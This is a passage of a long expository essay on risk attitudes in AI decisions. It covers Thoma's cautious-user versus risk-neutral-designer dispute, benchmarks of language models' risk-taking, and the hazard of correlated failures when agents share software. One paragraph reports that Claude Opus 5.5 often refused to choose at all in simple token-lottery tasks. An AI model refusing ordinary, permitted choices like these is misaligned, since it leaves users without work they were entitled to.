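| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.09 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.36 | 17.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 141.5 | 0.04% |

The agent switches from the safe rule to the gamble very early, at three cases. The last column rises between three and ten cases because each success saves three lives, so one success in three cases already equals the safe total. With the 34% gamble, the same agent stays with the safe rule until there are about 1,600 cases.

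Samuelson's theorem doesn't apply to this agent because the agent isn't maximising expected utility. How much a bet adds to the risk-weighted score depends on which other bets the agent evaluates with it.

The formula handles the lane case less well. With $r(p) = p^2$, staying in lane scores −0.0060 and changing scores −0.0040, so the agent changes lane even in a single case. For weightings of the form $p^k$, the agent stays in lane only if $k$ is above about 481. An agent that cautious would rather save one person for certain than take an even chance of saving everyone on Earth. Other shapes of $r$ could do better, but the ordinary caution that explains the rescue choice doesn't explain staying in lane.

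People who would stay in lane may instead think that a crash that kills two is more than three times as bad as one that kills one. But then they should also stay in lane in all 100,000 cases, since the 100 expected crashes that kill two would be worse than the 300 that kill one. Thoma rules out this reason by assuming that every death counts equally. The rescue case illustrates her argument better, because the preference for the safe option is easier to maintain under that assumption.

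### A disagreement without a collective action problem

In the prisoner's dilemma, both people can see that they would do better if someone made them both give up their caps. Thoma points out that users in her cases have no such reason to welcome a common rule. The rule leaves the outcomes and probabilities in each case unchanged and only replaces a cautious choice with a risk-neutral one. A user with $r(p) = p^2$ values the cautious option at 1 and the risk-neutral one at 0.75.

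The designer, looking at 100 cases, sees a near-certain gain from the same rule. The user and the designer can both be consistent, because the user faces one case while the designer faces all 100. Samuelson's colleague had to explain how he could hold both preferences at once, but here two different parties hold them.

The proof in the previous section fails here because risk-weighted scores, unlike expected values, can't be added across gambles. One hundred gambles that score 0.75 each when taken separately score 141.5 when taken together, rather than 75.

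In an earlier talk, Thoma gave another reason to think there is no collective action problem, which is that all the agents can share an interest in minimising deaths. But agents who share that interest can still have a coordination problem. Suppose 100 rescue centres all care about the total number of people saved everywhere, and all have $r(p) = p^2$. If the other 99 take the safe option, a centre that switches alone lowers the score from 100 to 99.75. If three switch together, the score rises to 100.09, and if all of them switch, it reaches 141.5. Everyone playing safe and everyone taking the risk are both equilibria, so the centres would welcome a common rule.

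Her conclusion therefore depends on what users are cautious about. The rule helps them get what they already want if they are cautious about the total across all cases, but it overrides their judgement if each is cautious about their individual case.

### Should a single choice count as part of a series?

One reply to Thoma is that the user's perspective is too narrow, because everyone makes many risky choices in a lifetime and a sensible person would judge each one as part of a policy for all of them. Thoma had used a similar argument against Buchak's theory in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). She argued that Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected-utility theory if rational agents judge whole courses of action.

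In her work on artificial agents, Thoma accepts that users who face a risky choice very often may have reason to be risk neutral about it. She thinks her two cases differ because they are rare and high-stakes. Most drivers will never face the lane case, and most human rescue coordinators will face such a dramatic choice at most once.

That seems right for the driver but is less convincing for the rescue centre, since one of her own examples of a user is a local authority that runs an automated rescue coordinator. Such an authority might well meet three cases like this over the life of the system, which is enough to change the choice of an agent with $r(p) = p^2$. At 34%, though, changing the choice would take far more cases than one authority is likely to see.

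The reply is weaker when people decide one case at a time. Suppose a cautious coordinator plans to take the risky option in three cases. When she reaches the third, the first two are settled, so she is choosing between a single gamble worth 0.75 to her and a certain 1, and she takes the safe option. Knowing this in advance, she has the same reason to play safe in the second case, and then in the first. Her plan works only if she can bind herself to it. A program with a fixed rule can carry out the plan for her, so the reply is stronger for machines than for people.

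It also needs a way to decide which series counts. The series could be a coordinator's career, a region's accidents over ten years or every accident in the country, and these can call for different choices. Someone who doesn't already care about the national total won't start to care because a designer has calculated it.

Investors often hold both perspectives. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is cautious about each investment and about how much money she will have at retirement. If her adviser makes the safe choice every time, she will very probably retire with much less. The adviser has to decide whether to respect her short-term preference or her long-term one.

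### Which perspective should a designer take?

Thoma gives arguments for both perspectives and doesn't settle on one. In favor of the user's perspective, she thinks it may be unfair to hold people responsible for choices they didn't control and wouldn't endorse. German law, for example, makes individual users liable for damage caused by parking distance control systems. A user is also closer to the harm, since they decide to switch the machine on, may watch the accident happen and have to live with the memory.

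The argument from responsibility is weaker than it looks because legislators can change who is liable. If the designer's rule saves more lives, they could make the company liable for it. The user's distress is harder to remove, but it has to matter a great deal to outweigh 50 lives in every 100 rescue cases.

Thoma's more promising argument for deferring to the user appeals to neutrality. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to accept, and some philosophers think governments and companies shouldn't impose one side's answer. Governments and companies could let users choose instead, and since no case affects another, one user's setting wouldn't interfere with anyone else's. Writers who favour adjustable ethics settings in cars are usually thinking of moral priorities, such as how much weight to give passengers. Thoma's argument implies that the cars would need adjustable risk settings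 as well.

This argument works best when users risk only what is theirs. In the lane case, the driver is safe whatever happens, and the setting determines the risks to a pedestrian and two people in another car. Their interests are a separate question. Thoma notes that stopping someone from harming others isn't usually paternalism, though she allows that it might be when several attitudes to risk are reasonable.

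The main argument for the designer's side is that designers decide thousands of cases at once. To build a cautious car, they would have to disregard about 100 extra deaths in every 100,000 cases. Thoma adds an argument about luck from the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. If two owners use identical cars in identical ways and only one happens to meet a stumbling pedestrian, it seems unfair to blame that owner alone. This is a reason to hold all the users together, or the manufacturer, responsible.

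The drawback of the designer's perspective is that a few companies or regulators take over decisions that individuals used to make, and sometimes decide them in ways those individuals would reject after careful thought. Thoma also doubts that sharing responsibility between designers and users avoids the disagreement, because before negotiating a rule they have to agree whether it covers one case or 100,000.

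The designer seems to have the better argument when strangers' lives are at stake, provided there are enough cases and their outcomes are independent. A user's preference for certainty is a weak reason to accept a near-certain increase in other people's deaths. The neutrality argument is much stronger when the user's own savings are at stake.

Much current practice already favours the designer's perspective, often without argument. Thoma cites the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines a rational agent as one that maximises its expected performance. If the performance measure counts each life equally, an agent built to that definition always goes to the second accident.

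### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of AI agent. A proxy represents its user, as an estate executor does, and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to get good results, so its developer can set its attitude to risk or let users choose from a small range.

Whether a proxy is more suitable depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's pension, and it pays off. If the client was cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she also minds having her savings put at risk, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer, and she would want a proxy.

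Investment funds show how a range of tools might work. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a comparison by the broker Charles Schwab of three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14.0%. An aggressive one would have reached $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Investors can choose among the portfolios without understanding each trade, but the options exclude extreme gambles, such as putting everything into lottery tickets.

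A developer may not know a user's attitude to risk. Buchak advises assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver finds that the back seatbelts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to delay the trip for repairs. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this treats losses as more important than missed gains, which already assumes a good deal of risk aversion. In the rescue case, Buchak's default could lead to choosing the safe option every time, which would save 50 fewer people per 100 cases on average.

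Clatterbuck and colleagues also expect automation itself to make people less cautious, because it lets people repeat choices they used to make only once. Their example is a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse once but accept 100 times. The researchers write that average winnings approach $250 a toss, but the correct figure is $125, half the difference between the win and the loss. The error matters because 100 tosses still have a 6.7% chance of losing money overall. If the loss were $500, the average would be $250 and that chance would be only 0.04%.

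### The risk attitudes of language models

Assistants built on language models also make risky choices, and developers seldom set these assistants' attitude to risk directly. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured models' attitudes to risk in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. In one experiment, they offered a model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated each of the eleven choices 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount at which it has no preference between the two. It should be about 10 for a risk-neutral agent, and a lower figure means more caution.

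OpenAI's full-sized models became less cautious with each generation. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues treat the last figure as perfect risk neutrality, presumably because a model that takes the certain amount when the two options have equal expected value will switch between 9 and 10. They think newer models are more neutral because those models are more likely to calculate the expected value and choose by it. GPT-5.6 Sol often did this even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints.

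Even GPT-4.1 was less cautious than the people Thoma has in mind. Its figure implies a weight of about 0.38 for a 50% chance. If it treated lives as it treated tokens, it would value the trip to the second accident at 1.14 lives and take the risk. It would make the safe choice only if its certainty equivalent were below 6.67 tokens.

Anthropic's models didn't follow the trend. Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse than other leading models and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. Opus 5 also gave less steady answers. Its certainty equivalent moved by up to 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the eleven options together or separately, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 didn't move. (One passage in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its own figures measure variation, and Opus 5 has the most.)

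These tests used only even chances, so they provide little evidence about small risks of disaster like those in the lane case. Mikaelson and colleagues also didn't separate caution from the possibility that extra tokens matter less. They warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real work. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden winds, judged how urgently patients needed care and divided money between investments. In each task they both acted and rated the danger from 0 to 100, so the researchers could distinguish a model that misjudged the danger from one that rated it accurately and took the risk anyway. Each model did each task 100 times.

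Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the least cautious model with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task agreed only weakly with the order in the other two, so the finding of consistency applies only to the other five models. The medical task also penalised underestimating a patient's needs more than overestimating them, so even a risk-neutral agent would have had reason to act cautiously there.

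The models varied much less in their attitudes to risk than the people, who ranged from very cautious to very bold. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback averages out the differences between people, though they couldn't test this from behaviour alone. If the models' range is as narrow as it appears, users who want an unusually cautious or bold assistant won't find one by switching between these models. Developers would have to create a wider range of attitudes deliberately.

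## What changes when all the agents run the same software?

The designer's argument for taking risks in thousands of cases depends on good and bad luck cancelling out, which happens only if the outcomes are independent. Agents that run the same software can all fail at the same time, so a thousand cases may give hardly more protection than one.

### Adding up correlated cases

Suppose each of $n$ cases has an outcome with variance $\sigma^2$, the square of its standard deviation. Suppose also that any two outcomes have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances plus a term $\rho\sigma^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of cases:

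$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{total}) = n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\rho).$$

In Thoma's driving case, changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people, so the variance in deaths per case is about 0.004. Over 100,000 independent cases, the expected number of deaths is 200, with a standard deviation of about 20. A correlation of 0.001 between cases multiplies the variance by 101 and raises the standard deviation to about 200, while the mean stays at 200. So small a correlation would be hard to notice between two cars, but it adds to the variance for every pair of cases, and 100,000 cases contain about five billion pairs.

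Dividing $n$ by $1 + (n-1)\rho$ gives the number of independent cases that would produce an equally steady average. If the correlation is 0.001, the average of 100,000 lane changes is as steady as the average of 990 independent ones, and adding more lane changes can't raise that number above 1,000.

The standard deviation alone doesn't determine how many people would die in a bad year. The table compares two ways the crash risk might vary between software releases. Both give a correlation of about 0.001 and an average of 200 deaths.

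| How releases vary | Deaths in 100,000 lane changes | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 300 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half never crash, and half crash in 0.2% of lane changes | 0 or about 400 | 201 | 50% |
| One in 1,000 crashes in 3.26% of lane changes, and the rest in 0.097% | About 194 or about 6,500 | 201 | 0.1% |

Staying in lane kills 300 people on average. With releases like those in the first row, changing lane has about a 50% chance of killing more people than staying, up from 0.01% when cases are independent. In the second row that chance is still tiny, but the bad release kills more than twenty times as many people as staying in lane would.

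Shared software would also correlate the deaths from staying in lane. If a bad release doubled the risk of both manoeuvres, changing lane would still kill a third fewer people than staying. So correlation weakens the designer's case only if a shared fault raises the risk of the bolder option more than that of the cautious one. The rescue case is the extreme example, because the safe option there can't fail.

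### When the verdict reverses

Suppose one flaw decides whether all 100 risky rescues succeed or fail. The risky rule then saves either 300 people or nobody, with equal chance. With the same cautious weighting as before, its score on Buchak's risk-weighted measure is 0.25 × 300 = 75, down from 141.5 with independent outcomes. The safe rule still scores 100, so it now ranks higher. The chance that the risky rule saves fewer people than the safe one rises from 0.04% to 50%, so the designer is in the same position as a user with one case.

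Partial correlation can be enough to reverse it. Suppose that with probability $c$ a single draw decides all 100 cases, and that otherwise each case has its own draw. Any two outcomes then have correlation $c$, and the risky rule scores approximately

$$141.5 - 133.1c + 66.5c^2.$$

This falls below 100 once $c$ exceeds about 0.39. Other patterns of dependence would put the threshold elsewhere.

A risk-neutral designer would keep the risky rule however correlated the outcomes are, because it still saves 150 people on average. Independence matters because it gives a cautious designer a reason to choose the risky rule too.

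### Gains that multiply

Correlation can do harm even without risk aversion if results multiply from one round to the next. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson's *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2011) discusses the biological version. Suppose each member of a lineage faces a gamble that doubles or halves its number of descendants with equal chance. The average multiplier is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25.

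If every member has a separate draw, a large lineage has about as many lucky members as unlucky ones in each generation, so it grows by about 25% each time. After 100 generations it is about 4.9 billion times its original size. If one draw decides for everyone, as a drought might, the whole lineage doubles in some generations and halves in others. A doubling and a halving cancel, so the long-run growth factor is $\sqrt{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$, or no growth. The average size still rises by 25% a generation, but only because of increasingly rare runs of luck. After 100 generations the median lineage is its original size, and 46% of lineages have shrunk.

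A cautious lineage that grows by 10% every generation would fall behind gamblers who draw separately, but it would beat about nine in ten lineages of gamblers who share a draw. Natural selection should therefore favour more caution about shared risks than about separate risks of the same size.

Lives saved in different accidents add up instead of multiplying, so this result doesn't apply to the rescue centres. It does apply to an investment firm whose thousand trading programs pool their money and redivide it equally each year. The firm's money grows by about 25% a year if the programs make separate bets of this kind, but has no long-run growth if they all run one model and place the same bet.

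### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. CNBC reported that the company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo published its own account three days after the outage. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its decision. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in these requests, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

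The cars all faced the same power cut, followed the same rule about when to ask for help, and relied on the same staff to answer. They had no common breakdown, since each car had its own battery and sensors and, by Waymo's account, the software was working as its designers intended. Human drivers faced the same unlit traffic signals, but they didn't all need an answer from the same staff.

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 cars together normally send 20 requests an hour and the staff can answer 60. If an outage makes each car ask once every two hours, 250 requests arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 190. A car that asks at the end of the first hour waits more than three hours. Each request now lengthens the wait for other cars, so the cars have lost payoff independence as well as statistical independence.

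Waymo said it would update the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively. Shared software makes such fixes easy, since one update reaches every car.

### The risk that fleet size doesn't reduce

Two Federal Reserve researchers, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate how much of a fleet's risk remains as it grows. Their paper is preliminary and doesn't represent the Federal Reserve's views. In their model, agent $k$ causes harm

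$$L_k = a_k J + \xi_k.$$

Here $J$ is a common shock, such as a bad update to a model that all the agents use. It equals $M$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. $a_k$ is how strongly the shock affects agent $k$, and $\xi_k$ is that agent's own bad luck, drawn separately for each agent with mean $\mu$.

Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst share $s$ of episodes. If the average $a_k$ is 1, the agents' own luck has finite variance and is unrelated to the shock, and $p$ is no larger than $s$, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

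$$\mu + \frac{pM}{s}$$

as the fleet grows. The agents' own bad luck averages out to $\mu$, but the common shock remains in full.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, $\mu$ is 0.15, the shock has size 1 and a 3% chance, and the measure covers the worst 5% of episodes. The shock occurs in three fifths of those episodes, so the expected shortfall is 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.75 per agent, compared with an average harm of 0.18. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real fleet. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the mathematics is familiar from loan portfolios, but they add the argument that a shared model affects agents the way a recession affects borrowers.

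Insurers have a direct interest in this remaining risk because one fault could bring claims from many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, the large models on which companies build their agents. It recommends excluding losses from failures at those providers until insurers can cover them.

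Different models don't necessarily remove the remaining risk. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's results, the agents' shocks are independent, but each agent adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the other agents' average harm to its own. Trading agents might do this by selling when others sell. As the fleet grows, its average harm approaches $\mu/(1-\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ is constant, so is this limit, and a large fleet has no unusually bad episodes.

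Suppose instead that $\lambda$ is 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average harm is 0.167 in calm conditions and 0.375 under stress. In the worst 5% of episodes it averages 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall. The agents share this risk because they all respond to the same stress by copying one another more.

The idea that copying increases under stress is a conjecture, according to Nagaraj and Lee. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language-model agents copied less than finance professionals did. The agents followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But agents told to maximise profit started to copy one another when copying was profitable.

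Agents that ignore one another can still make the same mistakes if they all read the same news. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) divides the part of agents' behaviour that doesn't correct a wrong price into habits common to one model family, responses to conditions all agents face, and individual noise. Mixing model families makes agents' habits less alike, but it doesn't remove their common responses to shared conditions.

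One experiment tested the effect of shared news in a simulated market. Every language-model trader received eight comments a round claiming that the asset's displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. Three models were tested in separate markets, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When every trader in a market used the same model, prices missed the true value by five to seven times as much as they did with random traders alone. With neutral comments, the same models had kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did. The experiment didn't include a market that mixed the three models, but the comments would probably have misled a mixture too, since they misled each model separately.

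### Programs written separately

Engineers have long hoped to avoid common-cause failures by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in a 1986 paper. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification for a missile-interception problem. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Most versions were very reliable alone, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

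A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered the explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on 10% of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on one in 10,000, even though neither programmer copied the other.

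Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this to AI systems that check one another's work. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that one system introduces a flaw on task $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that another system misses it. The average chance that a flaw gets through is

$$E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

The probability that one system makes a mistake and the other misses it equals the product of their average error rates plus the covariance of those rates across tasks. The covariance is positive when the first system tends to make mistakes on the same tasks where the second tends to miss them.

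*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's design with AI coding agents in place of students, using the same 200 admission tests and a million shared inputs. Ghanem reports that two replications with coding agents from that year found substantial common failure.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make strongly correlated errors in tests on questions with known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the earlier formula, three forecasts with that average correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

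Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people's forecasts would be worth about 2.1 independent ones. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

Estimation questions, such as rough calculations of large quantities, avoid that problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on them. The errors of two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 such answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from the median model alone were worth between 1.08 and 1.31 independent ones, depending on the test. Models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

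In the same research, a model's repeated answers showed almost no correlation once its average error on each question was subtracted, so the correlation comes from that average error. Repeated sampling therefore removes the random part of the error but leaves the average error on each question, much as Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs would suggest.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't seem to help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined language models that judge other models' answers, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed each model's response to the gap between price and true value. They calculated that averaging more models could not reduce the remaining variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model, so the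 average correlation was just under one half. Sharing a provider did not predict a higher correlation, but being more capable did.

Two details make the trading result less alarming. The scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, so models that responded sensibly to those would count as correlated without having made an error. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide less evidence about capability than 21 unrelated pairs would. However, Goel and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises.

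Some measures can exaggerate how often models fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ross and colleagues cite a larger comparison, of more than 350 models, in which the figure was roughly 60%. Neither percentage shows how often the models get the same question wrong.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often two models miss the same questions and how often their wrong answers match. It divides the number of questions to which both models give the same wrong answer by the number that at least one model misses. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions, including 10 that both miss, and give the same wrong answer to 8 of those 10. Their answers match on 80% of the questions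 they both miss, but the measure is only 8 out of the 30 questions that at least one misses, or 27%.

Small samples and quirks of the test can also mislead. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found GPT-4.1 and Claude confidently giving the same wrong answers, but one of its comparisons used only 12 questions and wasn't statistically significant. Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Within a single model, such patterns appeared only when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or a set of worked examples. Agents' errors could therefore become correlated through a shared set-up as well as a shared model.

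### What diversity buys and costs

Suppose a regulator requires that half of the 100,000 lane changes be made by cars running a second driving model that is as safe as the first. If the two models' faults are unrelated, the standard deviation of total deaths falls from about 201 to 143. If instead the correlation between models is about 65% of the correlation within one, roughly the ratio in the estimation tests, it falls only to about 183. Driving faults may be more or less alike across models than errors on estimation questions, so these figures only illustrate how the benefit depends on the correlation between models.

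The second model may also be less safe than the first. If it crashes in 0.15% of lane changes instead of 0.1%, and its faults are unrelated to the first model's, expected deaths rise from 200 to 250 while the standard deviation falls to about 160. A risk-neutral regulator would reject that tradeoff, but one who mainly feared a year with many hundreds of deaths might accept it.

This drawback appeared in the Colombian law test, where a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which one. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

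A different kind of check may help more than a second language model. Ghanem points out that models from different vendors are trained by different procedures but often share much of their training data. Rule-based tools and mathematical proofs of correctness can catch some faults that language models tend to miss together. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. But no check of this kind helps when the specification is wrong.

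Releasing software in stages limits how many agents a fault can reach. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, a common shock raises an exposed agent's chance of doing something irreversible from 1% to 50%. The expected shortfall per agent is 0.304 if the whole fleet is exposed, and their formula gives 0.157 if only half is.

Releasing software in stages also gives engineers time to notice a fault. The worst release in the earlier table, which crashes in 3.26% of lane changes, would cause about 33 crashes in its first 1,000 lane changes, while an ordinary release would cause about one. Stopping it there would limit the deaths to about 65 instead of 6,500. A release that crashes in 0.2% of lane changes is harder to catch, because it has about a one in seven chance of completing the first 1,000 without a crash. Staging also helps little with a rare outside event like the San Francisco power cut,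 which might not happen during a trial on part of the fleet.

Identical agents can match their choices more easily than diverse ones, which is an advantage when the agents affect one another.

Companies may also have little reason to pay for diversity. Ross and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which each company prefers the most capable model, although society would do better with a mixture. Whether this is really a collective action problem for the companies depends on who is harmed when many systems fail at once. Suppose two taxi firms can each choose the safer driving model or a slightly worse one. Each firm's passengers are safer with the better model whatever the other firm does, so both choose it, and an insurer or regulator bears the risk that both fleets fail together. But if a double failure would also overwhelm the ambulances that both firms' passengers rely on,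 the firms themselves could be worse off than if one had chosen the other model.

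## Would everyone at risk agree to minimise expected deaths, and keep to it?

Regulators have reason to worry about years in which many people die together, but someone crossing the road may care more about their own chance of dying. A shared software fault doesn't change that chance if it leaves the expected number of deaths the same. The dispute between cautious users and risk-neutral designers could disappear if everyone wanted the rule that gives them the best chance of survival, but they would agree on one rule only if they faced similar risks. Even then, someone who agrees to the rule may prefer to own a car that breaks it.

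### The argument for agreement

Suppose $N$ people use a road network, and person $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of dying on it in a given year. Whatever rule the cars follow, these chances add up to the expected number of deaths, $D$:

$$p_1 + \cdots + p_N = D.$$

If everyone is equally likely to be in any position, such as stumbling at the roadside or sitting in the car coming up behind, each person's chance of dying is $D/N$.

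Suppose self-driving cars in a country of 10 million people face Thoma's lane-changing choice 100,000 times a year. If a rule of staying in lane leads to an average of 300 deaths a year and a rule of changing lane leads to 200, a person's yearly chance of dying this way is 3 in 100,000 under the first rule and 2 in 100,000 under the second.

People with different attitudes to risk would still choose the same rule here. Each person either survives or dies, so the rules differ only in the chance of survival, and anyone who prefers a higher chance picks the rule with fewer expected deaths. Buchak's risk-weighted measure gives the same answer. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, a rule scores $r(1 - D/N)$, which rises as $D$ falls because $r$ increases with probability. With $r(p) = p^2$, changing lane scores 0.99996 and staying scores 0.99994.

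Thoma's cautious driver stays in lane to avoid killing two people at once. Someone who thinks only of their own survival has no reason to care whether a second person dies in the same crash, so they have no reason to share the driver's caution.

But most people care about more than their own survival, which can make them cautious again. Suppose the 10 million people are 5 million couples who always drive together. If cars change lane, about 100 couples a year die together, or 2 in every 100,000 couples. If cars stay in lane, about 300 couples a year lose one partner, or 6 in every 100,000. Parents who dread leaving their children orphaned might reasonably prefer that cars stay in lane, even though each parent is then more likely to die.

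Injuries also break the agreement, because they add a third outcome besides death and escaping unharmed. Suppose one rule leads to 200 deaths and 10,000 serious injuries, and another to 300 deaths and no injuries. Compared with the second, the first lowers a person's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 and raises their chance of injury by 100 in 100,000. People who think the injury is more than 1% as bad as death will prefer the second rule, and others the first.

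### Unequal exposure

Now suppose half the population only walks and the other half only travels by car. In Thoma's example, the self-driving car's own passenger is safe either way, so staying in lane endangers only pedestrians and changing lane endangers only people in other cars.

| Rule | Chance of death for each walker | Chance of death for each car traveller | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
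| Stay in lane | 6 in 100,000 | 0 | 300 |
| Change lane | 0 | 4 in 100,000 | 200 |

Walkers want cars to change lane and car travellers want them to stay, though nobody has the numbers wrong or an unusual attitude to risk. They disagree because changing lane moves the danger from walkers to car travellers, even though it saves 100 lives on balance.

Most people both walk and travel by car, so the conflict is usually milder than this. Suppose someone walks $w$ times and travels by car $d$ times as much as the average person, and their risks rise in proportion. Their yearly chance of death is $3w$ in 100,000 if cars stay in lane and $2d$ in 100,000 if cars change lane, so they prefer changing lane as long as $d$ is less than $1.5w$. Everyone can therefore agree, even if some people travel much more than others, as long as this condition holds for each person.

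A vote might not choose the rule that minimises deaths. If 9.9 million people only travelled by car and 100,000 only walked, staying in lane would give each walker a 300 in 100,000 chance of dying, while changing lane would give each car traveller a chance of about 2 in 100,000. If people voted for their own safety, the car travellers, who make up 99% of the population, would choose staying in lane, even though it would cause 100 more deaths.

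The groups may still reach agreement if they settle several rules at once. Suppose the two groups are again equal in size, and cars face a second choice at junctions, where the usual manoeuvre kills an average of 300 car travellers a year and the alternative kills 200 walkers. If cars stay in lane and use the usual manoeuvre, everyone's chance of death is 6 in 100,000. If cars switch to the alternative in both situations, it falls to 4 in 100,000. Each group loses from one change but gains from the two together. This bargain depends on the losses falling on different groups, so walkers would have no reason to agree to a long list of rules that all favoured car travellers.

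### Choosing without knowing who you are

Another way to deal with unequal exposure is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that a fair judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in society. For a society of $N$ people with utilities $U_1, \ldots, U_N$, the judge's expected utility is

$$\frac{1}{N}U_1 + \cdots + \frac{1}{N}U_N,$$

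which is simply the average utility. If only survival matters, the judge minimises expected deaths.

Real walkers know that they don't drive, so out of self-interest they would agree only to a rule that protects walkers. Harsanyi's judge ignores that knowledge for the sake of fairness. So even if the imagined agreement shows that a rule is fair, actual people may not accept or obey it.

John Rawls also imagined people choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", but he denied that they should assume equal chances. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that they would choose the arrangement in which the worst position is as good as possible. If the positions are the outcomes of crashes, this principle does not favour either rule, since the worst outcome is death under both. If the positions are each group's level of risk, it favours changing. With two equal groups, the worst position is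 a chance of 6 in 100,000 if cars stay in lane and 4 in 100,000 if they change.

Different group sizes can reverse this. If 9.9 million people only walk and 100,000 only travel by car, staying in lane gives each walker a chance of about 3 in 100,000, and changing lane gives each car traveller a chance of 200 in 100,000. Someone who protects the people at greatest risk would have cars stay in lane, at a cost of 100 more deaths a year. (Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and he might well have declined to apply it to driving.)

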